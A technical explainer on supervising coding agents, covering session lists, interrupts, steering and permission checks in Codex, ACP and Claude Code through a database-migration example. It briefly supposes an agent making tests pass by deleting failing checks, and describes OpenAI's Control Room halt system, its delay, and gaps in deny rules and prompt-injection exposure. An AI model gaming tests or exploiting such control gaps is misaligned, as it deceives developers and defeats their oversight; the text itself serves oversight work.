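A poorly written client can still lose this information. Microsoft stores the status as a number in which each binary digit is a separate flag. "In progress" is 8, and "input needed" is 24 (8 plus a flag of 16). A client can find all unfinished sessions by checking for the 8 flag, but if it checks only that flag, it will show the waiting migration as ordinary work.

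The number of changed files shown in the list can be too low, because the server may add up the changes from all chats or report only those of a single chat, whichever is easier to compute. The "read" flag means that the client has viewed the session since it last changed, not that the developer examined the changes.

The list of sessions may be incomplete. By default, the April 2026 version of Codex's interface returns only stored sessions that were started from the terminal or VS Code. Subagents, non-interactive jobs and sessions from other App Server clients appear only if the client requests them. A developer who assumes the default list is complete could overlook an agent started by a script.

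The list is easier to keep up to date if the harness sends changes as they happen. In March 2026, ACP added a notification that lets agents send new titles and similar details, so clients don't have to keep checking for them (Agent Client Protocol, *ACP Registry is stabilized*, 2026). Anthropic can also send a message to a customer's server when a hosted session goes idle. The customer could use this to alert the developer's phone when the migration needs approval, even if no client is connected.

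These lists are best at flagging problems the harness can detect, such as a crash or an unanswered request. Suppose one of the ten agents makes the tests pass by deleting the checks that failed. Its test command succeeds, its session becomes idle, and its line shows a few changed files, much as it would after a proper fix. If another agent applies its migration to the wrong database without an error, its line looks normal too. To catch either mistake, the developer has to open the session and check which files the agent changed or which database the command named.

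## Stopping work in progress

Suppose an agent has started a migration, and the developer sees from the command that it is changing the wrong database. Pressing stop sends an interrupt to the harness, which then has to end whatever is still running. This takes time, and the interrupt may not reach all of the session's work. Developers also interrupt agents to redirect them, but here the developer only wants the migration to end.

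The harness has to enforce the stop, because a message asking the model to stop works only if the model complies. Such a message also can't interrupt a command that is already running.

### From the stop button to the final status

In Codex, interrupting the migration produces messages like these, shortened here:

```
{"id": 31, "method": "turn/interrupt", "params": {"threadId": "thr_123", "turnId": "turn_456"}}
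{"id": 31, "result": {}}
{"method": "turn/completed", "params": {"turn": {"id": "turn_456", "status": "interrupted", ...}}}
```

The empty result returned for an interrupt only acknowledges it. OpenAI describes the interrupt as a request to cancel the turn, which ends later with the status `interrupted` instead of `completed` or `failed`. A database migration, for example, may still be changing rows in the meantime, so a client should show "stopping" until the final status arrives.

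The full sequence is much the same in any harness:

1. The client sends the interrupt, naming the session and, in Codex, the turn.
2. The harness acknowledges it.
3. If the model is generating a response, the harness aborts that call. While the migration runs, there is usually no call to abort.
4. The harness ends the tools that are running. For a shell command, it typically has the operating system signal the process, which may need a few seconds to shut down. If the process ignores the signal, the harness has to force it to end.
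5. The harness sends any outstanding updates, such as the command's last lines of output and the final status of each tool call.
6. The harness reports that the work has ended.

Stopping the tools is the least predictable step. If `./migrate.sh` starts a second program to do the work, stopping the script may leave that program running. If a tool runs on another company's server, the harness can stop waiting for the result, but the server may keep running the task.

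Some interfaces acknowledge even less than Codex does. Claude Managed Agents confirms only that it has queued the interrupt. In version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), `session/cancel` is a notification, so it gets no response. The harness confirms the cancellation later with an update that the session is `idle` with the stop reason `cancelled`, and it must send all pending updates for the cancelled work first. In version 1, under ACP's *agent-client-protocol 0.1.1*, the harness confirmed the cancellation in its response to the original prompt.

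The Agent Client Protocol (ACP) directs harnesses to stop model calls and tools "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline. It also recommends that a client mark unfinished tool calls as cancelled when it sends the stop request. This mark is only a display hint, and the harness's later updates replace it. The developer may therefore see "cancelled" for a few seconds beside a migration that is still running.

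The agent may also finish before the cancellation takes effect, in which case the original stop reason stands. A developer who presses stop and then sees `end_turn` should assume that the migration ran to the end.

### How much the migration changes before it dies

Suppose the migration changes 500 rows a second in a table of 100,000, and the script saves each change permanently as it goes. If the client sends the stop after 40 seconds and the process ends 3 seconds later, the script changes another 1,500 rows during the delay.

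| Seconds since the start | What happens | Rows changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The harness starts the migration | 0 |
| 40 | The client sends the stop and marks the migration "cancelled" | 20,000 |
| 43 | The process dies | 21,500 |
| Just after 43 | The harness reports `idle`, with the stop reason `cancelled` | 21,500 |

The migration changed 500 × (40 + 3) = 21,500 rows, 1,500 of them after the developer pressed stop. The session is correctly marked "cancelled", but 21,500 rows are now in the new format and 78,500 are still in the old one. A faster stop would have spared at most 1,500 rows, because the other 20,000 had changed before the developer reacted. Checking the database name before running the command would have prevented all 21,500 changes.

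If the script made its changes in a single transaction, a group of changes that a database applies completely or not at all, the database would normally discard all 21,500 changes when the connection closed. But a database server can keep executing a statement for a while after the program that sent it has stopped, so the only way to find out what happened is to query the database.

### Approvals and messages caught by the stop

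When the developer presses stop, the session may have unanswered approval requests and messages that the agent hasn't started processing. ACP version 2 has detailed rules for both, described here as drafted in early December 2026.

Suppose the migration is waiting for approval when the developer presses stop. In July 2026, the Agent Client Protocol draft required the client to answer every pending approval request in the session as cancelled. The newest wording makes the harness responsible, since only the harness can match each request to the work it belongs to. The harness must stop waiting for requests that belong to the cancelled work, treat them as not approved, and withdraw each one with a `$/cancel_request` message. The client should then close the dialog and answer with the outcome `cancelled`.

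The difference matters if a background task is also waiting for permission, say to download a package. Under the July rule, stopping the migration would have cancelled that request too. Under the new rule, the developer can still answer the request if the harness has listed the background task.

A permission dialog may stay on screen after the developer stops the work, because the program showing it may not support `$/cancel_request`. Agent Client Protocol's *Cancellation* makes this support optional, since some programs, such as those that can do only one thing at a time, may be unable to react to the request. The developer might then click "allow" on a migration they have already stopped. Once the cancellation is complete, the harness should ignore such late answers, even if they arrive while the agent is busy with another task, because they could otherwise start the migration.

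An approval and a stop can be in transit to the harness at the same time. If the approval arrives first, the harness may start the migration and then have to end it. The client should therefore keep accepting updates after it sends the stop, and the developer should check the migration's final status rather than assume it never ran.

If the developer typed "then apply the migration" while the tests were running, the harness may still be holding that message until it can add it to the conversation. A stop drops held messages, and the harness answers each one with the code -32800, meaning "request cancelled". benbrandt dates this rule to a revision of October 29, 2026, under which harnesses also hold or insert messages sent during active work instead of rejecting them.

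What happens to a message depends on when the harness receives it and whether it has already inserted it:

- If the harness is still holding the message when the stop arrives, it drops it.
- If the harness has already added the message to the conversation, the message stays there, although the stop ends the work it started.
- If the message arrives after the stop, it survives. The harness may add it to the conversation immediately, but it must report the cancelled work as finished before it starts anything new.

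If a message stays in the conversation history, the model receives it again with the developer's next request. The model may then treat an instruction such as "then apply the migration" as an unfinished job, so it is safer to tell the agent explicitly not to apply the migration.

### Why a stop is not an error

Software that calls a model API often raises an exception when something aborts the call. If the harness passed that exception on, a developer who pressed stop would see an error message. ACP therefore requires the harness to catch such exceptions and report `cancelled`.

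A developer would respond differently to the two labels. After `cancelled`, the developer knows that the harness received the stop and ended the agent's active work. After `error`, the developer knows that something failed, but would have to find out whether the migration did too. A client that automatically retries failed work might start the migration again.

A harness should report `cancelled` only if the user or the client chose to stop the work, for example with the stop button or by closing the session. If the harness stops because of its own timeout, it reports `error`. Limits on output and on model requests have separate stop reasons. The exception is a subagent, which also reports `cancelled` when its parent agent cancels its work.

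If the harness itself crashes, it can't report anything. The client has to detect the lost connection, and nobody knows how far the migration got until someone checks.

### How much a stop covers

"Stop" can mean ending a single command or everything in the session. The interfaces have separate controls for these, and choosing one that is too narrow can leave work, such as a migration, running.

| What the developer wants to end | Control | What may continue |
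|---|---|---|
| One request, such as a held message | `$/cancel_request` in ACP | The agent's current work, and the request itself if the harness ignores the cancellation |
| One tool call or process | `tool_call/cancel` or `terminal/cancel` in ACP | The rest of the turn |
| The current turn | `turn/interrupt` in Codex, `session/cancel` in ACP | Background work |
| One subagent | An interrupt naming that agent's thread in Managed Agents | The other agents |
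| All agents in the session | An interrupt naming no thread in Managed Agents | Work outside the agents' control, such as a custom tool on the customer's system |
| All background terminals | `thread/backgroundTerminals/clean` in Codex | The current turn |
| The whole session | `session/close` in ACP | Programs outside the harness's control |

The narrow controls suit the hung test run, where the developer wants to end one command and let the agent continue. In the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), a client can use them only while the harness advertises that it can cancel that item. Here too, the response only acknowledges the request and "does not mean the work has stopped". The client gets confirmation from a later update, which gives the exit status for a process or a final status for a tool call. The tool call's status may be `completed` if the tool finished before the cancellation reached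 it.

Cancelling only the migration process is risky because the turn stays active. The model may treat the failed result as an error and run the migration again, so the developer should end the turn as well.

When a session has subagents, the developer also has to choose which agents to interrupt. Suppose one subagent is searching the code for uses of a database table while another is applying a migration to that table. In Managed Agents, each agent has its own thread, and the developer can interrupt one agent by naming its thread. If the developer doesn't name a thread, the interrupt applies to every agent in the session, which is better when the developer doesn't know which agent started the command they want to stop.

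In ACP, cancelling a session also cancels the work of any subagent that the cancelled work is waiting on. A subagent running independently in the background continues, and the client can stop it directly only if the subagent advertises that it supports being stopped this way.

Background processes are the easiest to miss. In ACP, `session/cancel` doesn't affect background work that the harness has listed. If the agent had started the migration as a background command, the developer's stop at 40 seconds would end the agent's response but not the migration. At 500 rows a second, the process would finish all 100,000 rows 160 seconds after the stop. If the harness doesn't list its background work, the result is harder to predict, because ACP allows but doesn't require the harness to stop unlisted activity.

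A stopped agent may also start working again on its own when a background task finishes, to act on the result. A developer who stopped the agent and went to lunch could return to find that the migration had finished and the agent had started updating the code to match the new table. Ending the background task too, or closing the session, prevents this.

Codex has a separate method, `thread/backgroundTerminals/clean`, that stops all of a session's background terminals at once, so it would also end a test server if the agent had left one running. A similar-looking method, `command/exec/terminate`, cannot stop the migration because it ends only commands that a client started through `command/exec`, outside any agent session.

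The broadest control in ACP is `session/close`. It cancels the current work as `session/cancel` would, stops background work and frees the session's resources. Deleting a session is a separate operation that removes it from the list of sessions a client can reopen.

### Undoing what the agent has already done

After stopping the agent, the developer may want to return to the state before the migration. That can mean restoring the conversation, the project's files and the database, but no single control restores all three.

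Codex's `thread/rollback` method removes a chosen number of recent turns from the model's context and records the rollback in the session's log. This is useful when the agent has followed a wrong idea for several turns and the developer wants it to start afresh. The method changes only the conversation history, so the client has to restore the files separately.

Rolling back the conversation alone can make matters worse. The interrupted migration left 21,500 rows in the new format. If the developer removes that turn from the conversation, the model no longer has any record of the change. When the developer next asks for the migration, the agent may run it from the beginning. If the migration converts prices from dollars to cents, a second run would multiply those 21,500 prices by 100 again.

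Version control can usually restore the files. If the developer saved the project in Git before the session, they can discard the agent's edits and keep their own. A client could also apply Codex's combined diff of the turn in reverse. Neither method undoes changes to the database.

To undo the changes to the database, the developer needs something specific to the migration, such as a script that reverses it or a backup from before it ran. Multiplying by 100 is easy to reverse if the developer can tell which rows have changed. The values in a deleted column can be recovered only if someone kept a copy. Some outside effects, such as an email that the agent has already sent to customers, can't be reversed.

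Errors pose the same problem as interrupts. ACP warns that a failure doesn't undo the effects of tools that have already run, and that resending the same request can repeat them. The developer should check the table before asking the agent to try again.

In Codex, the developer can do this from inside the session. The `thread/shellCommand` method runs a command the user enters and adds its output to the session, so a query that counts the changed rows would show the result to both the developer and the model. The command runs outside the sandbox with full access, so OpenAI advises clients to offer it only for commands the user explicitly requests.

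### Halting jobs across an organisation

A company running thousands of agents can't rely on someone to find the right window and press stop. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes the company's safeguards for its most advanced models from training to release. One safeguard is a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A job is a research workload, such as training or evaluating a model, and may include many agents.

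OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system of the same name that tracks model use across the company's research infrastructure and works with its monitoring for misaligned behaviour. Either a person or the monitoring system can order a job to halt. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitoring system does this by sending the job's id to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and rejects the request if it doesn't.

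A halted job can keep running for up to 35 seconds because the software reuses recent permissions stored in a cache instead of checking with Control Room on every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay and aims to stop jobs immediately.

Refusing further model calls works even if the harness has a fault or ignores an interrupt, because the harness can't get more output from the model. But refusing calls doesn't end a command that is already running. In the example, the migration needs no further model output, so it could continue to the last row unless another control ended the process. OpenAI keeps research models in sandboxed environments, which limits what a command left running could reach.

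If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it covers also get no model output until it is working again. By contrast, an ACP harness may keep working after it loses contact with the client. OpenAI's choice makes sense for research jobs, which the company can usually run again, although an outage could halt many of them at once. The choice is harder for a migration on a live database, because cutting the agent off halfway could leave a table that the application can't read and no agent to repair it.

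## Giving new instructions while the agent works

Suppose the developer sees the agent rewriting the tests and types "leave the tests alone and fix the code" while the tests are running. The agent may act on that message within seconds or only after several more minutes of misguided edits, depending on how the harness delivers it.

### Queue, insert or restart

When a message arrives while the agent is working, the harness can hold it until the turn ends (queueing), insert it before the next step and let the agent continue (insertion), or stop the work and restart with the message. A step here means one model response plus running any tool calls it contains, because harnesses generally return a tool's result to the model before adding anything else. Some invented timings show the difference.

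| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model asks for an edit to a test, and the harness makes it | 0–11 |
| 2 | The model asks for a test run, and the tests run for 90 seconds | 11–110 |
| 3 | The model asks for an edit to another test, and the harness makes it | 110–121 |
| 4 | The model asks for a second test run, and the tests run for 90 seconds | 121–220 |
| 5 | The model writes its closing message | 220–230 |

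The developer sends the message at second 30.

| Design | When the model first receives the message | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing | Second 230 | No finished work, but the agent spends steps 3 to 5 on the wrong approach |
| Insertion | Second 110 | Nothing |
| Stop and restart | About second 33, if the tests take 3 seconds to end | The unfinished test run and its results |

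Insertion fits this case best because the agent will need the test results to fix the code. Queueing suits an instruction meant for later, such as "then update the changelog".

Under insertion, a message waits at most as long as the longest step the harness can't break. Here the longest wait is 99 seconds, for a message that arrives just as step 2 begins. The average wait for a message sent at a random moment is the sum of the squared step lengths divided by twice the total time: (11² + 99² + 11² + 99² + 10²) ÷ (2 × 230), or about 43 seconds. Three of the five steps last 11 seconds or less, but the developer is much more likely to be typing during a long one. A harness that can abort a model response would cut the longest wait to 90 seconds, the length of the test run, but it would have to end the tests too to cut the wait further.

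By the same arithmetic, an inserted message can't stop a migration that is already running, so the developer needs an interrupt instead. The 100,000-row migration takes 200 seconds. If the developer sends "skip the migration" ten seconds after it starts, the model receives the message 190 seconds later, when the script has already changed every row.

In Claude Managed Agents, a client can stop and restart the agent by sending an interrupt event followed by a user message event, and it can send both in one call. According to Anthropic, the agent applies the interrupt, the session reports that the old turn has ended, and the next turn starts with the new message. The interrupt stops a model response immediately but can take longer while tools are running.

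The client can track both events through their `processed_at` timestamps, which stay empty while an event is queued. A few kinds of event, including custom tool results, skip the queue and come back with the timestamp already set.

Managed Agents also has a `system.message` event for instructions that should outlast the current turn, such as "never edit the tests". Its text has the same authority as a system instruction and applies to the accompanying turn and all later ones. Only newer Claude models support it. While a session is idle and waiting for an answer about a tool call, the server rejects a system message unless it follows a tool result in the same request.

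### Steering a Codex turn

Codex clients steer with `turn/steer`, which adds text to the turn in progress:

```
{"id": 32, "method": "turn/steer", "params": {
  "threadId": "thr_123",
  "input": [{"type": "text", "text": "Leave the tests alone and fix the code."}],
  "expectedTurnId": "turn_456"}}
{"id": 32, "result": {"turnId": "turn_456"}}
```

In OpenAI's April 2026 documentation, a request to steer the agent must include the id of the turn the client expects to be active. The request fails if the session has no active turn or if the id doesn't match. A successful request produces no new `turn/started` notification, and steering can't change settings such as the model.

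The id matters because the client's view of the session is always slightly out of date. Suppose messages take 40 milliseconds to travel each way, and the developer sends "skip the migration" just as the agent finishes:

| Milliseconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The server ends `turn_456`, with the migration applied, and sends `turn/completed` |
| 20 | The client, which still shows the turn as active, sends the steer |
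| 40 | `turn/completed` reaches the client |
| 60 | The steer reaches the server, which rejects it because no turn is active |
| 100 | The error reaches the client |

The client still has a message that the model never received. It could automatically submit the text as a new turn, which would be fine for "leave the tests alone and fix the code" but more dangerous for "skip the migration". The migration has already run, so the model might take the message as a request to undo it and start reversing changes on a live database. A safer client would put the text back in the input box and tell the developer that the turn ended before the message could be delivered, and that the migration ran.

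Suppose a colleague on another client starts `turn_457` at 50 milliseconds to apply the migration to a test copy of the database. The id lets the server reject the developer's message, which would otherwise go to that turn and might cancel the wrong job.

A steer can also arrive just before the turn ends, too late for the model to use it in that turn. *Proposal*, a GitHub discussion about adding steering to the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), notes that Codex keeps its own queue of pending steers and requeues them when a turn completes. A success reply therefore confirms only that the server accepted the message; the agent may not have acted on it before the turn ended.

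Codex also has `thread/inject_items`, which adds material to the session's history without starting a turn. The harness includes that material in later requests to the model. A client could use this to record that the test database is unavailable until noon.

### What accepting a prompt means in ACP

Version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) uses one method, `session/prompt`, for both new tasks and messages sent while the agent is working. According to the ACP migration guide, a busy harness either inserts a prompt right away or holds it, and it inserts held prompts in the order it received them.

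Accepting a prompt means inserting it: the harness has added the message to the conversation and given it an id and a position relative to the other messages. Receiving the prompt, holding it or reserving an id for it doesn't count. In the July 2026 draft of the Agent Client Protocol, the harness answered an accepted prompt with an empty reply, and the client learned the message's id from a separate update. The reply now contains the id, and the harness may send it only after insertion:

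```
{"id": 2, "result": {"messageId": "msg_user_8f7a1"}}
```

Suppose the developer sends "leave the tests alone and fix the code" at second 30 and "then update the changelog" at second 40. A harness that holds both messages until the next break inserts them in that order at second 110, then replies to each. Until then, the client can show both messages as waiting. Another harness might hold them until second 230. Both harnesses comply with the Agent Client Protocol, which lets the agent determine whether a message inserted during active work steers that work or starts something new.

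A third harness might insert the first message at second 30 and reply immediately, even though the model can't receive it until the tests finish at second 110. The protocol allows this too, because insertion doesn't mean the model has received the message. A client that marks the message "read" when the reply arrives would do so 80 seconds too early.

The id also prevents confusion when several people use one session. If the developer and a colleague both send "run the tests again", benbrandt points out that matching the messages by text or order of arrival is unreliable. Each client finds its own message using the id in the reply it receives. That reply can arrive before or after the update that shows the message in the conversation, so a client that has already displayed the message should attach the id to it rather than display it again.

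Once the harness has inserted a message, it must reply with the id even if the work then fails. It reports that failure separately. An error in reply to a prompt therefore always means the message did not enter the conversation, so the client can send it again without creating a duplicate.

Taking a message back is harder, because harnesses don't have to support cancelling a single request. A developer who wants to withdraw a held message, such as "then apply the migration", may have to stop the agent's current work as well.

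### When the reply gets lost

Suppose the developer sends "apply the migration" from a train and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The message may have been lost, the harness may be holding it, or the agent may already be running the migration. The migration may never happen if the client doesn't resend the message, but resending it could make the agent run the migration twice and corrupt the data.

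Reconnecting and reading the history may not show whether a message ran. Harnesses don't have to keep every message, so one that is missing from the history may still have run. An identical message in the history may have been sent earlier or by a colleague. benbrandt's proposal left this ambiguity unresolved, with a client-generated token as a possible later remedy.

By early December 2026, the protocol text had adopted that remedy as an optional *idempotency key*, a random string that identifies one submission. The client creates the key when the developer presses Enter and sends the same key with every attempt. Here is how it would go:

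1. The client sends "apply the migration" with the key `k1`.
2. The harness inserts the message as `msg_9` and starts the work, but the reply gets lost.
3. The client reconnects and sends the same text with `k1` again.
4. The harness recognises the key and returns `msg_9` without inserting a second message.

If the developer deliberately asks for the migration again, the client uses a new key. After an error reply, the client can reuse the old key because the harness hasn't recorded it.

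The key works only while the harness stores it. If the harness keeps a message in the history, it must store the key for as long as it keeps the message, including after a restart. For other messages, such as a command that the harness handles without calling the model, it may delete the key once the session is no longer active on a connection. If a client resends the command after that, the command could run twice. When a duplicate would matter and the client can't rule one out, the protocol's advice is for the client to tell the developer that the message may already have run, rather than resend it automatically.

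### Letting the developer choose

In ACP, the developer can't yet say whether a message should change the current work or wait for its end. *Proposal* would add a method called `session/inject` with two modes:

- `steer` delivers the message at the earliest safe break. If a tool is running, the harness lets it finish first. If the model is writing a response with no tool call in progress, the agent may interrupt the response or let it finish.
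- `queue` holds the message until the session is idle. The harness delivers queued messages in the order they arrived.

An agent would report the modes it supports, so an editor could hide the steering button for an agent that can only queue messages. The harness would show the message in the conversation when it was delivered, so every connected client would have the same history.

The proposal left some cases unresolved. If the migration is waiting for approval and the developer types "skip the migration", the harness could reject or queue the steer, depending on the agent. Refusing the approval request is the safer way to keep the command from running. Another unresolved case is a cancellation that arrives while the harness is delivering a steer. The proposal cites a Codex bug report as evidence that leaving the order of the two implicit causes problems.

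An ACP maintainer welcomed the idea and invited a formal proposal for version 2, and a draft followed. The protocol text of early December 2026 still leaves explicit steering and queueing to future capabilities.

Docker Agent, a program for running agents from configuration files, separates messages meant for the current turn from those meant to run after it. Docker's *API Server* lists `/steer` for the first kind and `/followup` for the second. The agent loop picks up steered messages after the tools have run and before it checks whether to stop, so a correction that arrives during the last tool call can still change the outcome. The loop takes follow-ups one at a time and gives each its own turn.

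Follow-ups can carry an idempotency key, and the reply to each includes a status. `queued_streaming` means a turn is running or starting, and `duplicate` means the server had already received the message. `queued_idle` means the session was idle and will process the message on its next turn, so a client shouldn't show the message as work in progress.

Docker also lets clients check whether an agent supports steering during a turn. Agents that run through an outside harness are marked as not supporting it, so a developer who delegates the test fixes to one of them may have to wait for the turn to end or stop the agent.

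### Whether the model follows the message

A model may not act on a new instruction even when it arrives quickly. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025), using maths and programming problems. They altered a detail of each problem and supplied the correction while the model was still reasoning. In one programming problem, a jury awarded scores from 0 to *y*, and the correction changed the range to 1 to *y*. A model that ignored the correction would normally get the answer wrong.

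The researchers recorded each model's complete reasoning, cut it at points between 10% and 90% of its length, inserted the correction and let the model continue. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. When the cut was at 30%, roughly 80% of the errors fitted a pattern the researchers call "self-doubt", in which the model's reasoning casts doubt on the correction and continues with the original problem. This happened even though the system prompt included a warning that updates might arrive. One of the main models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little self-doubt.

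The wording of the insertion made a large difference. The researchers added a short passage in the model's voice, stating that the model had verified the update came from the user. This removed the problem on two easier maths sets and reduced it on competition maths and programming. Sending the correction as a new user message worked better than inserting it into the reasoning without the passage, but slightly less well than inserting it with the passage.

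Continuing also usually took less reasoning than starting again. On the programming problems, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of its normal reasoning, even when corrections came late. Restarting at the 90% mark would use about 190%, counting the discarded work.

Asking a model to hurry can also make it less accurate. When Wu and colleagues told models to answer faster, accuracy on the harder problems fell by up to 30%, partly because some models stopped reasoning almost immediately.

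These results bear only indirectly on coding agents. The main experiments used three fairly small open models, because the interfaces to closed models don't let anyone insert text into their reasoning. The problems also involved no tools. A harness that inserts messages between steps doesn't interrupt the model's reasoning and may get better results.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation closer to the developer's. Agents carried out 165 tasks on websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. When an agent was 60% of the way through its original course of action, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake in the request or withdrew a detail. The agent then continued from where it was.

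The researchers compared these runs with ones in which the agent never received the message, and judged both against the user's final request. For added requirements, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved without the message | Tasks solved with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 |
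| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 |

The messages clearly helped, but even the best model failed 74 of the 165 tasks after receiving one. The comparison can't show how many of those failures happened because the model handled the message badly, since some tasks may have been too hard for it anyway. Separating the two causes would require runs in which the agent had the complete request from the start. The Claude models are several releases old by December 2026, so current ones may well do better.

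Corrections gave the clearest evidence that agents used the new information. Most models solved almost none of those tasks without the correction, while Opus solved more than half within about 15 actions after receiving it. Across all three kinds of message, success rose quickly for about ten actions and then levelled off. But the runs with added requirements averaged only 10 to 15 actions, so these results are weak evidence about coding sessions with hundreds of tool calls.

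The models' extra work was mostly generating more text rather than taking more actions. With an added requirement, Haiku produced 44% more output on average and Opus 8% more. Much of the increase came from tasks that failed both with and without the message. An agent that writes at length after a correction may therefore be struggling with it.

The results for withdrawn details are a poor guide to how agents will handle an instruction like "skip the migration". In the benchmark, agents that never received the withdrawal still solved a fair share of the tasks, so missing it often did no harm. But an agent that misses "skip the migration" changes the database. Zou and colleagues also scored whether agents reached the right final result, not whether they avoided a forbidden action along the way.

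In the example, the developer can check after second 110, when the model has received the message and outputs its next edit. If that edit changes the faulty code, the agent is probably following the correction. If it changes another test, sending the same message again may not help, and the developer should stop the turn before the next 90-second test run.

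## Changing the mode, model or permissions of a running session

The Claude Agent SDK, Codex and the Agent Client Protocol (ACP) all let a client change settings in an existing session, so the developer can tighten supervision before the migration. Whether this protects the database depends on what the new mode controls and how soon it takes effect.

### What a mode alters

In the Agent Client Protocol, a mode can affect the system prompt, the tools available to the model, and whether the agent asks permission before running a tool. If the developer switches to a planning mode before the migration, the harness might add an instruction to plan without changing anything. It might stop offering the file-editing tool, or check every tool call and hold back those that make changes.

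An instruction works only if the model follows it. Removing a tool prevents only the actions that go through that tool, so a model without an editing tool can still change a file through the shell. A check on each tool call applies whatever the model outputs, but it covers only what the harness can identify in the call.

In most terminal sessions, Claude Code's plan mode blocks edits until the developer approves the plan. But Claude Code no longer enforces that block if the session was started with the option to switch to `bypassPermissions`, the mode that skips nearly all checks. The model is still instructed not to edit, but if it attempts an edit, Claude Code runs it without asking.

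In `default` mode, which the terminal shows as "Manual", a person reviews most actions. Interactive terminal sessions now normally start in `auto` mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of a person. Applications built on the SDK still start in `default` unless the programmer or a settings file sets another mode.

### The six checks on a tool call

Claude Code checks each tool call in a fixed sequence, which Anthropic described in November 2026 as having six steps. Any step can settle the call or pass it to the next step.

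1. Hooks, the application's own functions, run first. A hook can refuse the call. If a hook approves it, Claude Code still checks the deny and ask rules.
2. Deny rules block any call they match, in every mode.
3. Ask rules send a matching call to the application for confirmation, even in `bypassPermissions`. In `dontAsk`, a mode for unattended work, Claude Code denies the call instead.
4. The permission mode comes next. `bypassPermissions` approves almost everything that gets this far. `acceptEdits` approves file edits and a few file commands, such as `mv` and `rm`, inside the project. `default` and `dontAsk` pass the call on.
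5. Allow rules approve the calls they match. Claude Code also approves some calls here without a rule, such as reading a file in the project.
6. The callback, a function called `canUseTool` that the programmer supplies, decides whatever is left. It might show the developer a dialog. In `dontAsk`, Claude Code skips the callback and denies the call.

The table applies these steps to an SDK session with a callback but no hooks, ask rules or allow rules. A deny rule covers the migration script, and the developer's organisation has turned auto mode off. The numbers show which step decides.

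| Call | `default` | `acceptEdits` | `plan` | `dontAsk` | `bypassPermissions` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | Callback decides (6) | Approved (4) | Callback decides (6) | Denied (6) | Approved (4) |
| Run the tests | Callback decides (6) | Callback decides (6) | Callback decides (6) | Denied (6) | Approved (4) |
| Delete the home directory with `rm -rf ~` | Callback decides (6) | Callback decides (6) | Callback decides (6) | Denied (6) | No automatic approval (4) |
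| Run `./migrate.sh`, which the deny rule matches | Denied (2) | Denied (2) | Denied (2) | Denied (2) | Denied (2) |

If auto mode were available, the classifier would review the test run in `plan` mode. Plugins can also change the outcomes in the table, because a type of plugin code called a mod can approve some calls that Claude Code would otherwise deny.

Claude Code treats the home directory as a "critical path", along with places such as the root of the file system and the session's working directory. No allow rule or hook can approve an `rm` command that Claude Code recognises as deleting one of these. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the developer gets a prompt or the command fails, depending on the client. The terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody responds. After three prompts time out, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind immediately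 until the developer sends a new message.

This protection depends on recognising the command. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some `rm` commands, and that other approved commands can delete the same directories. Deny rules have a similar limit. A rule against writing to `/secrets` stops Claude's file tools and shell commands such as `tee`, but not a script that opens the files itself. A rule against `./migrate.sh` wouldn't catch a new Python script that makes the same changes to the database. If the migration must not happen, it is safer to also keep the live database's password out of the session.

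### When the callback never runs

A programmer might write a callback that refuses any shell command naming the live database. The callback only receives calls that no earlier step has decided, so it can miss some commands even though it appears to check them all.

The test runs soon produce too many prompts, so the programmer adds `Bash`, the name of the shell tool, to the list of allowed tools. That entry approves both the tests and the migration at step 5, so the callback that would have caught the wrong database never runs. The narrower rule `Bash(npm test)` would have approved the tests and left the migration for the callback.

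The TypeScript version of the SDK warns about some of these mistakes. It does so once, at the start, if the programmer supplies a callback and also lists a bare tool name or starts in `bypassPermissions`. It doesn't warn about `acceptEdits` or allow rules in settings files, so the absence of a warning doesn't mean the callback receives every call.

The `bypassPermissions` mode approves unlisted tools at step 4, so listing only `Read` as an allowed tool doesn't limit the agent to reading. The programmer needs a deny rule to limit the agent.

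Anthropic recommends using a hook that runs before each tool runs when a check has to cover every call. The database check would then come first, and any call it rejected would stay blocked even in `bypassPermissions` mode. If the developer only wants to confirm the migration script, an ask rule for that command is simpler.

### How soon a change applies

In the SDK, the programmer changes the mode with `setPermissionMode()`, or `set_permission_mode()` in Python. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, from May 2026, explains that the new mode "takes effect immediately for all subsequent tool requests". Other settings take longer, and some never change:

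| Setting changed during a Claude session | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Permission mode | At the next tool request |
| Model | At the next call to the model, within the current turn |
| Permission rules and hooks, through `applyFlagSettings()` | On the next turn |
| System prompt options | Never in this session, even though the call to change them succeeds |

A response that is already under way finishes on the old model. Subagents keep their own model.

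Suppose the developer decides during the test run that nobody should apply the migration today, and the client uses `applyFlagSettings()` to add a deny rule for `./migrate.sh`. If the tests pass and the model asks to run the migration in the same turn, the old rules still apply to that request. If the client had switched the session to `default` mode instead, the request would have gone to the callback, unless an allow rule matched it.

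Anthropic suggests that a client tighten permissions after the agent has read untrusted input. The delay also matters here, because the agent could read a malicious instruction and act on it in the same turn. A client could interrupt the turn before changing the rules, or change the mode first and the rules afterwards.

A later call can also undo an earlier one:

```
applyFlagSettings({ permissions: { deny: ["Bash(./migrate.sh)"] } })
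applyFlagSettings({ permissions: { allow: ["Bash(npm test)"] } })
```

The second call replaces the whole `permissions` object from the first, so the deny rule disappears. The client has to send both rules together.

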